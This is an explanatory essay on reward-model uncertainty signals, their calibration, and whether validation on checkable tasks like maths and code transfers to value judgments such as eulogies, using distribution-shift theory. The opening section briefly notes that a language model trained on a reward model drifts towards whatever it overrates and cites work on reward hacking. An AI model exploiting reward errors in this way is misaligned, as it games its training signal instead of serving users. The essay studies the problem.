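# Whether reward-model uncertainty checked on verifiable tasks can be trusted for value judgments

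## Reward models, their uncertainty and how it is checked

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the quality of another AI system's output. Chatbot developers train one because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The reward model learns from many such comparisons, and developers then use its scores in place of a human rater's. They can use the scores to pick the best of several drafts, or to train a language model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

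A reward model's scores can be wrong, and training a language model on wrong scores makes the problem worse, since the language model drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates. Some reward models therefore give an uncertainty signal with each score, a number meant to estimate how likely the score is to be wrong. Researchers can validate this signal by comparing it with the reward model's actual errors on checkable tasks such as mathematics or code, where a program, a proof or agreeing experts can mark each answer right or wrong. They cannot do the same for uncheckable judgments, such as whether a eulogy strikes the right tone or whether a firm should leave a market, because no accepted answer exists when someone has to make the judgment. Anyone who uses the signal for these judgments has to rely on its record on checkable tasks. How far that record justifies trusting the signal depends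 first on what the scores and signals consist of.

### From comparisons to scores

A rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks one as better. To learn from such marks, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single number, *r*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

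$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the rater chooses A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, and the push on the gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the rater did not choose. That probability is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B, so a surprising choice moves the scores more. Training consists of repeating this step over tens of thousands of pairs.

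The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 predict the same choices as 2 and 1, with a probability of 0.73 that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. The gap also reflects disagreement among raters. If seven raters in ten prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85; if they split evenly, it is zero. But a model that has learned nothing relevant about two answers may also give them a gap near zero. The probability predicts what raters will choose, not how much data supports that prediction. For this reason, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a plain Bradley–Terry score provides no measure of uncertainty and that developers have to add one by other means.

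Some developers skip the special training and instead prompt a language model with instructions, the question and both answers, then use its verdict. Such a judge model can serve as a reward model, and it offers more ways to get an uncertainty signal.

### How the signals are computed

The most common uncertainty signal for a trained reward model is ensemble spread. Developers train several reward models from different random starting points, sometimes on different resamplings of the comparisons, and measure how far their scores differ. To save computing power, many share one language model and train only several small scoring layers on top. If five members score an answer 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 0.6, the mean, 1.0, becomes the score and the standard deviation, 0.32, becomes the signal. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing such signals, builds an interval of two standard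 deviations either side of the mean, here from 0.37 to 1.63. It counts a comparison between two answers as confident when their intervals do not overlap.

An ensemble of five members gives only a rough estimate of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance computed from five scores at about 71%. A second problem is that training uses only the differences between scores, so two members can agree on every comparison and still score every response ten points apart, which would look like enormous uncertainty. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps all scores centred on zero, and notes that practitioners often overlook this step. This kind of fix does not help when the members share a mistake, because their scores then show no disagreement about it.

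A Bayesian approximation needs only one trained model and estimates how far its weights could have differed while still fitting the data. In the version that *RewardUQ* tested, the language model stays frozen, so that each prompt and answer becomes a fixed list of numbers *z*, and training fits a single linear layer on top. The method starts from a bell-shaped prior over that layer's weights and approximates what remains plausible after the data by another bell curve around the best fit (statisticians call this a Laplace approximation). The uncertainty of a score is then

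$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

where the matrix *H* adds up how much the two answers in each training pair differed, direction by direction, plus a constant from the prior. With one direction and a constant of 1, ninety-nine pairs that differ by one unit make *H* equal to 100, and an answer one unit out along that direction gets an uncertainty of 0.1. With no training pairs in that direction, the same answer gets 1.

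Reversing every rater's choice would not change any of the uncertainties in this simplified calculation, because *H* depends on where the compared answers lie, not on which of them won. The signal therefore measures how unfamiliar an answer is, given the training pairs, not whether the raters chose well. A related technique, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the network on each of, say, twenty passes and uses the spread of the results to estimate uncertainty.

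Researchers can estimate a judge model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tried between five and thirty repetitions and settled on ten, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random each reply is). If eight of the ten verdicts favour A, the confidence in A is 0.8. According to the textbook, practitioners often set the temperature to zero to make a judge's ratings steadier, but that would remove the variation this method depends on. Repetition also takes more compute than stated confidence, where the prompt instructs the judge to write a number for its confidence next to the verdict. Stated confidence tends to be too high.

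The last kind of signal, which Radharapu and colleagues proposed, comes from a probe of the judge's hidden states, the internal activations a language model computes for each token. The researchers let the judge write out its reasoning and verdict, took the hidden states at the final token, and fitted a linear regression that predicts from them whether the verdict was right. The fit minimises the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The probe needs one pass through the judge and roughly a tenth of the computation of repeated sampling. But fitting it requires thousands of verdicts already marked as right or wrong. The other signals can be computed without such marks, though checking how good they are still requires them.

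### Calibration and ranking

A signal is calibrated when verdicts given with confidence *p* turn out right in a share *p* of cases, so that of all verdicts given at 0.8, eight in ten are right. To measure departures from this, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and the share of right verdicts in each bin, and average those differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

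$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

This is the expected calibration error (ECE), where zero means perfect calibration. Its value changes with the width of the bins, a known weakness, so Radharapu and colleagues also report a more stable measure.

Discrimination is how well the uncertainty signal ranks wrong verdicts as less certain than right ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random right verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

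If seven of ten verdicts are right and a signal gives all ten a confidence of 0.7, they fall in one bin where average confidence equals the share of right verdicts, so the ECE is zero. But every pairing of a right verdict with a wrong one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, and using the signal to choose three verdicts to recheck would catch an average of 0.9 errors, the same as choosing at random. A second signal that gives 0.99 to each right verdict and 0.95 to each wrong one has an AUROC of 1, and rechecking the three lowest-scored verdicts catches every error. However, its ECE is 0.28 with bins a tenth wide, and anyone who reads 0.95 as "almost certainly right" is wrong all three times. The first signal has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.21 against 0.27, although only the second helps locate errors.

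Saying that a reward model's uncertainty passed a check may mean that it separates right answers from wrong ones or that it is well calibrated, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the other. Radharapu and colleagues make this point about their own field, where most earlier probes aimed at separating right answers from wrong ones and theirs aims at calibration. They also found that judges with and without additional training had similar calibration despite different accuracy.

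### A model's doubt and the raters' disagreement

Both of these measures take for granted that each verdict is right or wrong. With preferences there is a prior difficulty, because a probability of one half can arise in two quite different ways. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data or better reasoning would reduce. Rater disagreement is spread in human verdicts on the same item, and it may remain however much data anyone collects. *RewardUQ* sets out the standard way to separate a model's doubt from randomness in the choices themselves, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty:

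$$\text{Var}[Y] = \text{Var}_\theta\bigl[E[Y \mid \theta]\bigr] + E_\theta\bigl[\text{Var}[Y \mid \theta]\bigr]$$

Here *Y* is 1 if the rater prefers A and 0 otherwise, and *θ* ranges over the plausible reward models, such as the members of an ensemble. The first term on the right is epistemic and the second aleatoric. If both members of a two-model ensemble give A a probability of 0.5, they both predict an even split among raters, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.25. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.5 and the total still 0.25, but about 0.20 of it is epistemic. More comparisons would probably show which member is right in this second case, but would only confirm the split in the first.

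*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) similarly treats each human label as a coin toss whose bias depends on the item. If a share *p* of people would give an item a positive label, the variance of their labels is *p*(1 − *p*). Hiring more raters gives a more precise estimate of *p* but does not reduce that variance.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence on how much of the disagreement in real preference data is lasting. It examined two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of answers. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Outright errors in an answer played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and closer reading might have resolved those disagreements.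 Length, format, complexity and ambiguous prompts were much more common causes. Some disagreements were matters of taste. For example, one prompt asked for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and raters differed over which of two nonsense poems was better, which further data seems unlikely to resolve.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models score the two answers in a contested pair about as far apart as in a pair where raters agreed. One large public reward model gave its higher-scoring answer an average probability of 0.84 where raters agreed on a winner, and still 0.76 where most raters had called a tie.

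One remedy is to have the reward model predict a variance as well as a score, but comparisons alone cannot determine that variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* for the usual model, in which scores follow a normal distribution. Scores of 2 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1 each predict that A wins 76% of the time, and so do scores of 4 and 2 with a standard deviation of 2 each. No number of pairwise choices can distinguish the two cases. The paper's solution adds two coarse labels per answer, for whether its quality clears a low bar and a high bar, and it proves that two bars are enough. In the experiments those labels came from other reward models or from judge models, so any errors in the labels carry over into the variance. A single variance may also describe human ratings poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026)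 reports that repeated human ratings often fall into clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering around a mean.

Much of the work on uncertainty assumes this problem away. *RewardUQ* explicitly assumes that every choice comes from one fixed reward function plus random noise, so two groups with opposed tastes look the same as one group that chooses erratically. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separates epistemic uncertainty, measured by the spread across an ensemble, from disagreement, measured by the spread among human annotations. But it then assumes that a function of the two bounds the size of the reward model's error. This is a strong assumption, since an error that all the raters and all the ensemble members share produces no spread of either kind.

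### How answers get checked

Whether anyone can test a signal depends on what there is to test it against. Tasks fall into four rough groups.

| What settles the answer | Example | When the answer key exists |
|---|---|---|
| A program or a proof | Does this function pass its tests? | At once |
| Experts who agree | A graduate-level chemistry question | When the experts have written the key |
| A later outcome | Will this price rise lose the firm a tenth of its customers within a year? | After the event |
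| Nothing agreed | Which of two nonsense poems is better? | Not when someone has to judge, and perhaps never |

The groups classify questions, and a single subject usually contains questions from several groups. Medical ethics includes questions about survival rates that a later outcome settles, and business strategy includes many forecasts. But an outcome can settle a forecast without settling whether the decision was good. A firm that raises its prices learns how many customers left, but never what would have happened at the old prices. Checks by program can also miss errors. The textbook points out that a reward model trained only on whether the final answer is correct takes no account of errors in the reasoning. Expert keys hold only as long as the experts agree, and a question on which they disagree moves to the bottom row.

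Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards that a rule can verify against a known answer from rewards learned from human or AI preferences. One limitation they list for verifiable rewards is that they are tied to particular tasks and do not generalise far. Developers use learned reward models largely for tasks that rules cannot verify, where the models' uncertainty is also hardest to check.

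Researchers sometimes report results for verifiable and preference tasks side by side. Radharapu and colleagues trained their probes on data with a correctness part (about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and coding) and a preference part (about 10,200 pairs on which people had voted). The judge is right when it picks the correct answer in the first part and the answer that a person chose in the second, so "accuracy" is measured against a different standard in each.

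### What *RewardUQ* found

Until recently, most papers on reward-model uncertainty used one method and reported whether it helped with a later task. *RewardUQ*, which appeared in February 2026, compared four: an ensemble of twenty small scoring layers on a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight lightly retrained copies of the whole model, Monte Carlo dropout, and the Bayesian linear layer. It trained each on three preference datasets of roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, starting from language models of several sizes, and tested them all on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as preferred.

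The methods were ranked by a new score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. A method that gets 100 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and 10 wrong, 2 of them confidently, scores about 0.33 at the chosen setting. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small layers beat it on one of the three training sets.

The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen improved greatly when they started from a model already tuned as a reward model on some 26 million preference pairs. When they started from a general-purpose language model, they did worse than the two methods that retrain it. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, with an ECE below 0.1 in the cases examined closely.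 Some of that similarity may come from the procedure, which discarded any configuration with an ECE above 0.05 on held-out training data before ranking the rest. The paper did not test reinforcement learning, so its results cover the signals on a fixed set of answers, not on answers from a language model that has learned to get high scores.

All of these results use preference labels as the standard of correctness. Radharapu and colleagues describe RewardBench as weighted towards chat and human preference, with safety, coding and reasoning pairs included, so a well-calibrated signal on it mostly predicts which answer people like. (One of the training sets, UltraFeedback, took its labels from AI feedback.) *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) instead tests a reward model for individual reasoning steps on four benchmarks of visual questions,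 most of them mathematical. It also reports ECE, along with an average Brier score of 0.123 against 0.167 for a rival method, but these figures measure how well the model predicts whether reasoning is on course for a correct answer. *RewardUQ* computes its measures separately for chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning and then averages the four. Its headline figures therefore combine pairs in which one answer is wrong with pairs that depend on taste, and a method could do well on the first kind and badly on the second without this showing in the average.

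## The inference from checkable to uncheckable judgments, premise by premise

Suppose a developer has validated an uncertainty signal on mathematics, code and science questions, and verdicts given at a confidence of 0.9 turned out right nine times in ten. The developer now wants to rely on the same signal when a reward model judges eulogies or business plans. That step is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

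1. On checkable tasks, the signal tracks error: verdicts with lower confidence are wrong more often, at roughly the rates the signal implies.
2. Uncheckable judgments have a standard of correctness, so a verdict on them can be wrong.
3. The model produces the signal for uncheckable judgments in the same way as for checkable tasks.
4. Errors in uncheckable judgments come from the same sources as errors on checkable tasks, in similar proportions.
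5. Therefore the signal tracks error in uncheckable judgments too.

Anyone who acts on the uncertainty signal for a eulogy assumes line 5, so it is useful to call that line the transfer premise, although it is the conclusion of this argument.

Validation directly tests only premise 1, and even that premise often holds only after the model is corrected. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examined process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, on mathematics problems. The models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially on harder problems and when weaker language models had written the solutions. Calibrating them against the true success rates largely removed the bias, but this requires problems with known answers.

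Premise 2 can fail on conceptual grounds, whatever the evidence shows. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a study of coding agents whose work a test suite could check, notes that calibration becomes ill-defined for creative tasks such as writing and design. If nothing makes a verdict on a eulogy right or wrong, it is meaningless to say that such verdicts are right nine times in ten. Majority votes, expert consensus or considered judgment might supply a standard, and the rest of the argument assumes that something does.

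Premise 3 is trivially true in the sense that the developer runs the same code on both kinds of question, but that code can pick up different things on each. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted probes to tell right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and then applied them to HaluEval, a set of made-up and genuine answers. The probes scored an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe refitted on HaluEval reached 0.99. The hidden states therefore carried information about correctness on both datasets, but in nearly perpendicular directions.

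Other work on probes has had mixed results. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes generalise reasonably well to new datasets within a domain but not consistently to other domains, and *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit from moving probes between factual recall, logic and mathematics. But *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate "companion" to predict confidence on mathematical reasoning and found that it stayed well calibrated on factual questions. All of these tests moved a signal from one checkable domain to another, because the researchers could measure the result only there.

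Developers usually have the least evidence for the remaining premise, premise 4. It matters because the same process can produce the uncertainty signal on both verifiable tasks and value judgments, and the signal can still mean something different in each.

### The equal-reliability condition

Let *S* be the confidence attached to a verdict, and let *Y* be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A calibration record carries over when

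$$P_{\text{checkable}}(Y=1 \mid S=s) \;=\; P_{\text{uncheckable}}(Y=1 \mid S=s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

In words, verdicts given with the same confidence must be right equally often in both domains. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, base their analysis of judge models on this conditional probability. They point out that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the judge.

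The condition preserves calibration but not discrimination, because it does not limit how often each score occurs. Discrimination can also survive when the condition fails. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing adjustment of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, so scores can rank well and still be wrong as probabilities.

Similar inputs do not guarantee equal reliability. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example with points on a line between 0 and 1. The source domain, where labels are available, has points at odd multiples of a tiny distance, all labelled 0. The target domain, where the classifier will be used, has points at even multiples, all labelled 1. A classifier that makes a single cut can hardly tell the two sets of points apart, yet the cut that labels every source point correctly gets almost every target point wrong. Similarity between questions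 concerns only the inputs, but the condition also concerns the answers.

Calibration can also fail to transfer when the source and target have the same score distribution and overall accuracy. In a construction by Afrin and Shihab, half of the verdicts get a score of 1/4 and half get 3/4 on both the source and the target. On the source, the verdicts scored 1/4 are right a quarter of the time and those scored 3/4 are right three quarters of the time. On the target, these two accuracy rates are swapped. Half of all verdicts are right in both cases, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 1/2.

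The condition can also hold when the inputs differ a great deal. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for calibration to hold when the inputs change. It concerns the inputs that share a confidence score, not the whole distribution of inputs. A developer therefore needs to ask which verdicts receive a confidence of, for example, 0.9, and whether the same mixture receives that score in the new domain.

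### How 90% becomes 62%

Suppose a judge model's verdicts at a confidence of 0.9 come about in two ways. In sound verdicts, the judge works through the substance of the two answers, and it is right 94% of the time. In misled verdicts, polished prose draws the judge towards the weaker answer, and it is right only 14% of the time. The judge attaches the same 0.9 to both. (The figures are invented, but any figures of this kind would make the point.)

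On the checkable test set, 5% of these verdicts are misled. Of 1,000 verdicts given with 0.9 confidence, 950 are sound and 50 are misled. The right verdicts include 893 of the sound ones and 7 of the misled ones, for a total of 900, so the signal looks perfectly calibrated.

In the uncheckable domain, 40% of the verdicts at 0.9 are misled, perhaps because style matters more there and substance is harder to compare. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 564 of the 600 sound ones and 56 of the 400 misled ones are right, for a total of 620. Accuracy at 0.9 drops to 62%, and a developer who expected 100 errors gets 380.

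| Share of misled verdicts at 0.9 | Accuracy at 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 5% (the checkable test set) | 90% |
| 17.5% | 80% |
| 40% | 62% |

Neither the judge nor the way it computes confidence changed, and sound and misled verdicts are each as accurate as before. Premise 3 is true and the conclusion is false, because the proportions in premise 4 moved. In general, if *k* stands for the way a verdict came about,

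$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s) = \sum_k P(k \mid S=s)\; P(Y=1 \mid k, S=s).$$

Reliability is the same in the new domain if both factors on the right do not change, or if changes in them happen to cancel. The proportions have to be compared at each level of confidence. Even if misled verdicts are no more common overall in the new domain, high-confidence verdicts could be less reliable if more of the misled ones came with high confidence.

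A larger test set would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of accuracy on a mixture that the developer will not meet. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 checkable verdicts at 0.9 would cut the standard error of the measured 90% accuracy from about one percentage point to about a tenth of a point.

### Two worlds with the same data

The two-worlds argument shows that a developer cannot, in general, detect the change in the mixture from the uncheckable questions alone, without an answer key.

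Suppose the model's verdicts on uncheckable questions at a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time in world A and 62% of the time in world B. In both worlds, the developer has the same model weights and activations, the same checkable test set with answers, and the same uncheckable questions with the model's verdicts and scores. Any method of estimating accuracy must use this material, so it gives the same estimate in both worlds. An estimate of 90% is exact in world A but 28 points off in world B. An estimate of 76% is 14 points off in both, which is the smallest possible worst-case error.

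Afrin and Shihab prove a version of this for calibration. Their method may use labelled source data and unlabelled target data, including the judge's scores, and they place no restriction on how correctness depends on the question and the score in the target domain. Suppose all target items are identical, and the verdict is right with probability 1/4 in one case and 3/4 in another. The method has the same data in both cases, so it must return the same number, and its error is at least 1/4 in one of them.

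Looking inside the model would replace one assumption with another, which may be easier to defend. If the developer found an internal mark that identifies misled verdicts, they could measure the 40% and compute 62%, but only by assuming that sound verdicts are right 94% of the time on uncheckable questions, as they are on checkable ones. In World B, it might instead be that only 5% of verdicts are misled and the sound ones are right about 65% of the time, which also comes to 62%.

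Another objection, specific to value judgments, is that it may seem impossible for two worlds to be alike in every other fact and yet differ in which eulogy is more fitting. But the argument only requires the two worlds to agree on everything the developer has observed. They may differ in facts nobody has observed, such as what the mourners would have felt about the other eulogy, how the firm would have done in the market it left, or what people would conclude after longer reflection.

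The result also limits methods that give a set of answers instead of a probability. For each question, conformal prediction produces a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one with, say, 90% probability. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that if there are no labelled data from the target domain and the guarantee must hold for every possible relation between inputs and labels there, the sets become essentially vacuous in the worst case. For example, if a judge is choosing between answers A and B and the right choice is in effect a coin toss, the method must return "A or B" for at least 80% of the questions to contain the right answer 90% of the time.

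### What the impossibility results assume

These arguments belong to older work on distribution shift, the study of how classifiers behave on data unlike their training data. The theorems are easy to overstate if their assumptions are left out.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, address the developer's problem almost directly. They ask when someone can work out a fixed classifier's accuracy on a target domain without target labels. They assume the developer knows the labelled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs perfectly, so sample size is not an issue. Their Proposition 1 states that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible relation between inputs and labels in the target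 domain.

To prove this, suppose two relations both fit everything known but disagree about some inputs. We can then build a classifier that, wherever they disagree, predicts the label that is less likely under the first relation than under the second. Its error is higher if the first relation is true than if the second is, and the data cannot show which is true. The result covers classifiers in general, so it does not rule out that a particular judge has a predictable accuracy. It also shows only that assumptions about the shift are necessary, and leaves open whether any are reasonable.

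Garg and colleagues illustrate the point with two common assumptions. Covariate shift assumes that the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label given an input stays fixed, and that every target input is also possible in the source. Label shift assumes that the mix of labels changes but the distribution of inputs for each label stays fixed. Either assumption makes it possible to estimate accuracy without target labels, but the two estimates differ for the same data, so no single method is right in both cases.

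A simple example shows the clash. The only input is the signal, either high or low, and the label is whether the verdict was right. Suppose half the verdicts on a hard checkable test set are right, and the signal is high for 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. A verdict is then right 80% of the time when the signal is high and 20% of the time when it is low. On the uncheckable questions, the signal is high for 32% of verdicts. If a high signal still means an 80% chance of being right and a low one 20%, about 39% of these verdicts are right. If instead the signal is still high for 80% of right verdicts and 20% of wrong ones, only 20% are right, and a verdict with a high signal has a 50% chance of being right.

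A developer could describe either case as "the signal works the same way there". Premise 3 suggests label shift, in which right verdicts get the same spread of scores in both domains, and so do wrong ones. The equal-reliability condition is covariate shift with the score in place of the input, so a given score corresponds to the same chance of being right in both domains. Both can hold together only if the model is about equally accurate in the two domains or the signal carries no information. If the model is less accurate on uncheckable judgments but scores right and wrong verdicts as it did before, its stated confidence will be too high.

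Evidence on which description fits is divided. *Shared Doubt* (2026) found that when confidence probes were moved between languages, calibration transferred better the closer the model's accuracy was in the two languages, as expected under label shift. Afrin and Shihab moved judges between eight tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and code, and found no dependable link. The difference in accuracy between two tasks correlated at 0.25 with how badly a calibration adjustment transferred, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation fell to 0.09 when they replaced the model whose answers the judges were marking. A correction that assumes label shift left the scores worse than no correction in 49% of cases. The pattern between languages may be simpler because translating a question leaves the task the same.

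*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) covers a related task: learning a good target classifier, rather than only estimating how good one is. The learner has labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. The paper studies three assumptions: that the inputs in the two domains look similar to the classifiers in use, that some single classifier in that class does well in both domains, and that covariate shift holds. Covariate shift plus either one of the others is not enough. In the survey's exact form of the result, however small the permitted difference in inputs (or the best classifier's combined error), there are domains for which every learner, with any amount of data, has an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2 on some labelling. The theorems also put mild conditions on the class of classifiers. For example, the theorem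 that drops the shared-classifier assumption requires a class too simple to fit every possible labelling of the inputs.

The two remaining assumptions, similar inputs and a shared good classifier, do suffice. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask when a classifier trained on a source can be expected to do well on a target, and the survey gives their answer as a bound. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it is

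$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \text{source error} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda.$$

Here *d* measures how well classifiers of the kind in use can tell the two sets of inputs apart, and it can be estimated from unlabelled data. The last term, *λ*, is the smallest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on the two domains. With a source error of 0.05, a *d* of 0.1 and a *λ* of 0.3, the bound on target error is 0.40. The survey calls *λ* non-estimable because measuring it usually requires some target labels.

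For uncertainty, the classification problem is whether a verdict is right, and the signal is the classifier. Then *λ* is small if a single rule can pick out wrong verdicts in both domains, which is close to what premises 3 and 4 claim together. Such a rule seems to exist for some pairs of checkable domains. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training probes jointly on several datasets raised transfer for Mistral-7B by 42 percentage points on science questions and 33 on common-sense questions. No one can compute *λ* for eulogies without first deciding which verdicts are right.

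The usual remedy for a difference in inputs is to reweight the source, so that checkable items resembling the target count for more. Ben David and colleagues show that this is unreliable in general, because reweighting can greatly improve learning on one task and badly damage it on another even when the data from the two tasks are indistinguishable. Reweighting also needs overlap between the source and target inputs. When Afrin and Shihab tried it, a simple classifier using only the words of the questions told the domains apart almost perfectly, and reweighting left the average Brier score unchanged at 0.362. Mathematics problems and eulogies have even less in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that making two sets of inputs look alike cannot create labels where the source has no information.

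### What follows, and what does not

The record on checkable tasks fits world A and world B equally well, so the developer cannot tell from it alone which world is the actual one. The signal may still work on uncheckable judgments, as it does in world A, but trusting it there requires a further assumption.

Every extrapolation needs an assumption like this. Trusting a signal on mathematics problems written in July because it was validated on problems written in June requires one, since two possible worlds can match on the June problems and differ on the July ones. Even a score on held-out test data predicts future accuracy only if future questions come from the same distribution, yet nobody gives up testing for this reason. If the two-worlds argument were enough to reject a signal on eulogies, it would also be enough to reject it on next month's mathematics, so anyone who distrusts the signal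 only on eulogies needs a reason to think the assumption is weaker there.

The theorems are also worst-case results, and they count strange worlds equally with ordinary ones. Methods that the theorems say must sometimes fail can do well in practice. Garg and colleagues propose one themselves. It finds the confidence threshold that a share of source items equal to the source accuracy exceeds, and then takes the share of target items above that threshold as the estimate of target accuracy. Across a range of image and language datasets its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. (In the example above it would not help. If the scores on uncheckable questions have the same distribution as on the test set, it predicts the same accuracy for both.)

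A signal can in practice rank verdicts backwards in a new domain. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes produced approximately reversed rankings on the same target.

Transfers between checkable domains, where we can see the outcome, can provide evidence for or against an assumption about transfer to uncheckable ones. Afrin and Shihab ran 1,176 such transfers with thirteen judges. In the main set, with eight small open models, a one-parameter correction for overconfidence fitted on all the other domains lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.163, compared with 0.171 when it was fitted on sixteen labelled items from the target domain. This is evidence that some features of overconfidence are shared across domains. But the correction fitted on other domains made scores worse in 17% of transfers, compared with 9% for the one fitted on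 target labels. A more flexible, two-parameter correction fitted on a single other domain made them worse in 34% of transfers, and in 55% with four somewhat stronger judges. Each domain had only forty items, so the averages are more reliable than any single transfer.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, proposed this approach for reward models. They accept that it is hard to know whether a reward model generalises to domains where nobody can measure the result, and suggest predicting this from how it handles loosely analogous shifts between measurable domains. One of their results shows how such a test can mislead. A reward model based on LLaMA-30B learned to judge answers to Python programming instructions and then picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. This was partly because the models tended to prefer text that a language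 model finds likely, which was usually the better answer in both subjects. On examples built to separate likely text from good answers, the models often failed. Newer models may differ, but a signal can still pass a transfer test because two checkable domains share a clue that the uncheckable domain lacks.

Successful transfer between checkable domains is therefore evidence about transfer to uncheckable ones, but using it requires another extrapolation. The evidence is stronger the more closely the tested transfer resembles the untested one. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that learned uncertainty signals transferred best between tasks with similar cognitive processes. By that standard, a reward model's record on checking arguments for gaps is better evidence about its judgments of policy arguments than about its judgments of poems.

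Afrin and Shihab conclude that transferring a confidence score requires "target evidence or a defended transport assumption". *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that developers should first state how they take the two domains to be related, and then choose a method that is valid under that relation. Once the assumption is stated, people can also argue about how strong it needs to be. In the example of sound and misled verdicts, suppose a developer wants at least 80% accuracy at a confidence of 0.9. If sound and misled verdicts keep their accuracies of 94% and 14%, the developer has to defend the claim that at most 17.5% of the verdicts at that confidence are misled, which is three and a half times the share on the test set, and does not have to show that reliability is equal in the two domains.

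## What a value judgment can be right or wrong about

Premise 2 of the argument holds that a verdict on an uncheckable judgment can be wrong. Suppose a developer reports that a reward model is 80% confident one eulogy is better than another. Nobody can test that report until the developer says what would make the verdict right. The developer could have at least six standards in mind, and 80% means something different under each.

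| Standard of correctness | What 80% confidence means | Whether anyone can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Eight in ten such verdicts match what most raters choose | Yes, by polling raters |
| Distribution of human verdicts | Four people in five would give this verdict | Yes, with many raters for each question |
| Expert consensus | Eight in ten such verdicts match what the experts agree on | Only where the experts agree |
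| Considered judgment | Eight in ten such verdicts would survive careful reflection by some chosen group | In part, by letting people reflect and asking again |
| A fact independent of opinion | Eight in ten such verdicts are true, whatever anyone thinks | Not directly |
| A written specification | Eight in ten such verdicts match what the developer's document requires | Yes, where the document is clear |

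Majority vote is the easiest standard to apply. In *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026), listeners chose which of two captions better described how someone was speaking. They disagreed on 45 of the 100 items, partly because the researchers deliberately oversampled close calls, but the majority's choice still served as the reference. A panel of judge models matched that choice on 85.9% of the 99 items the panel decided.

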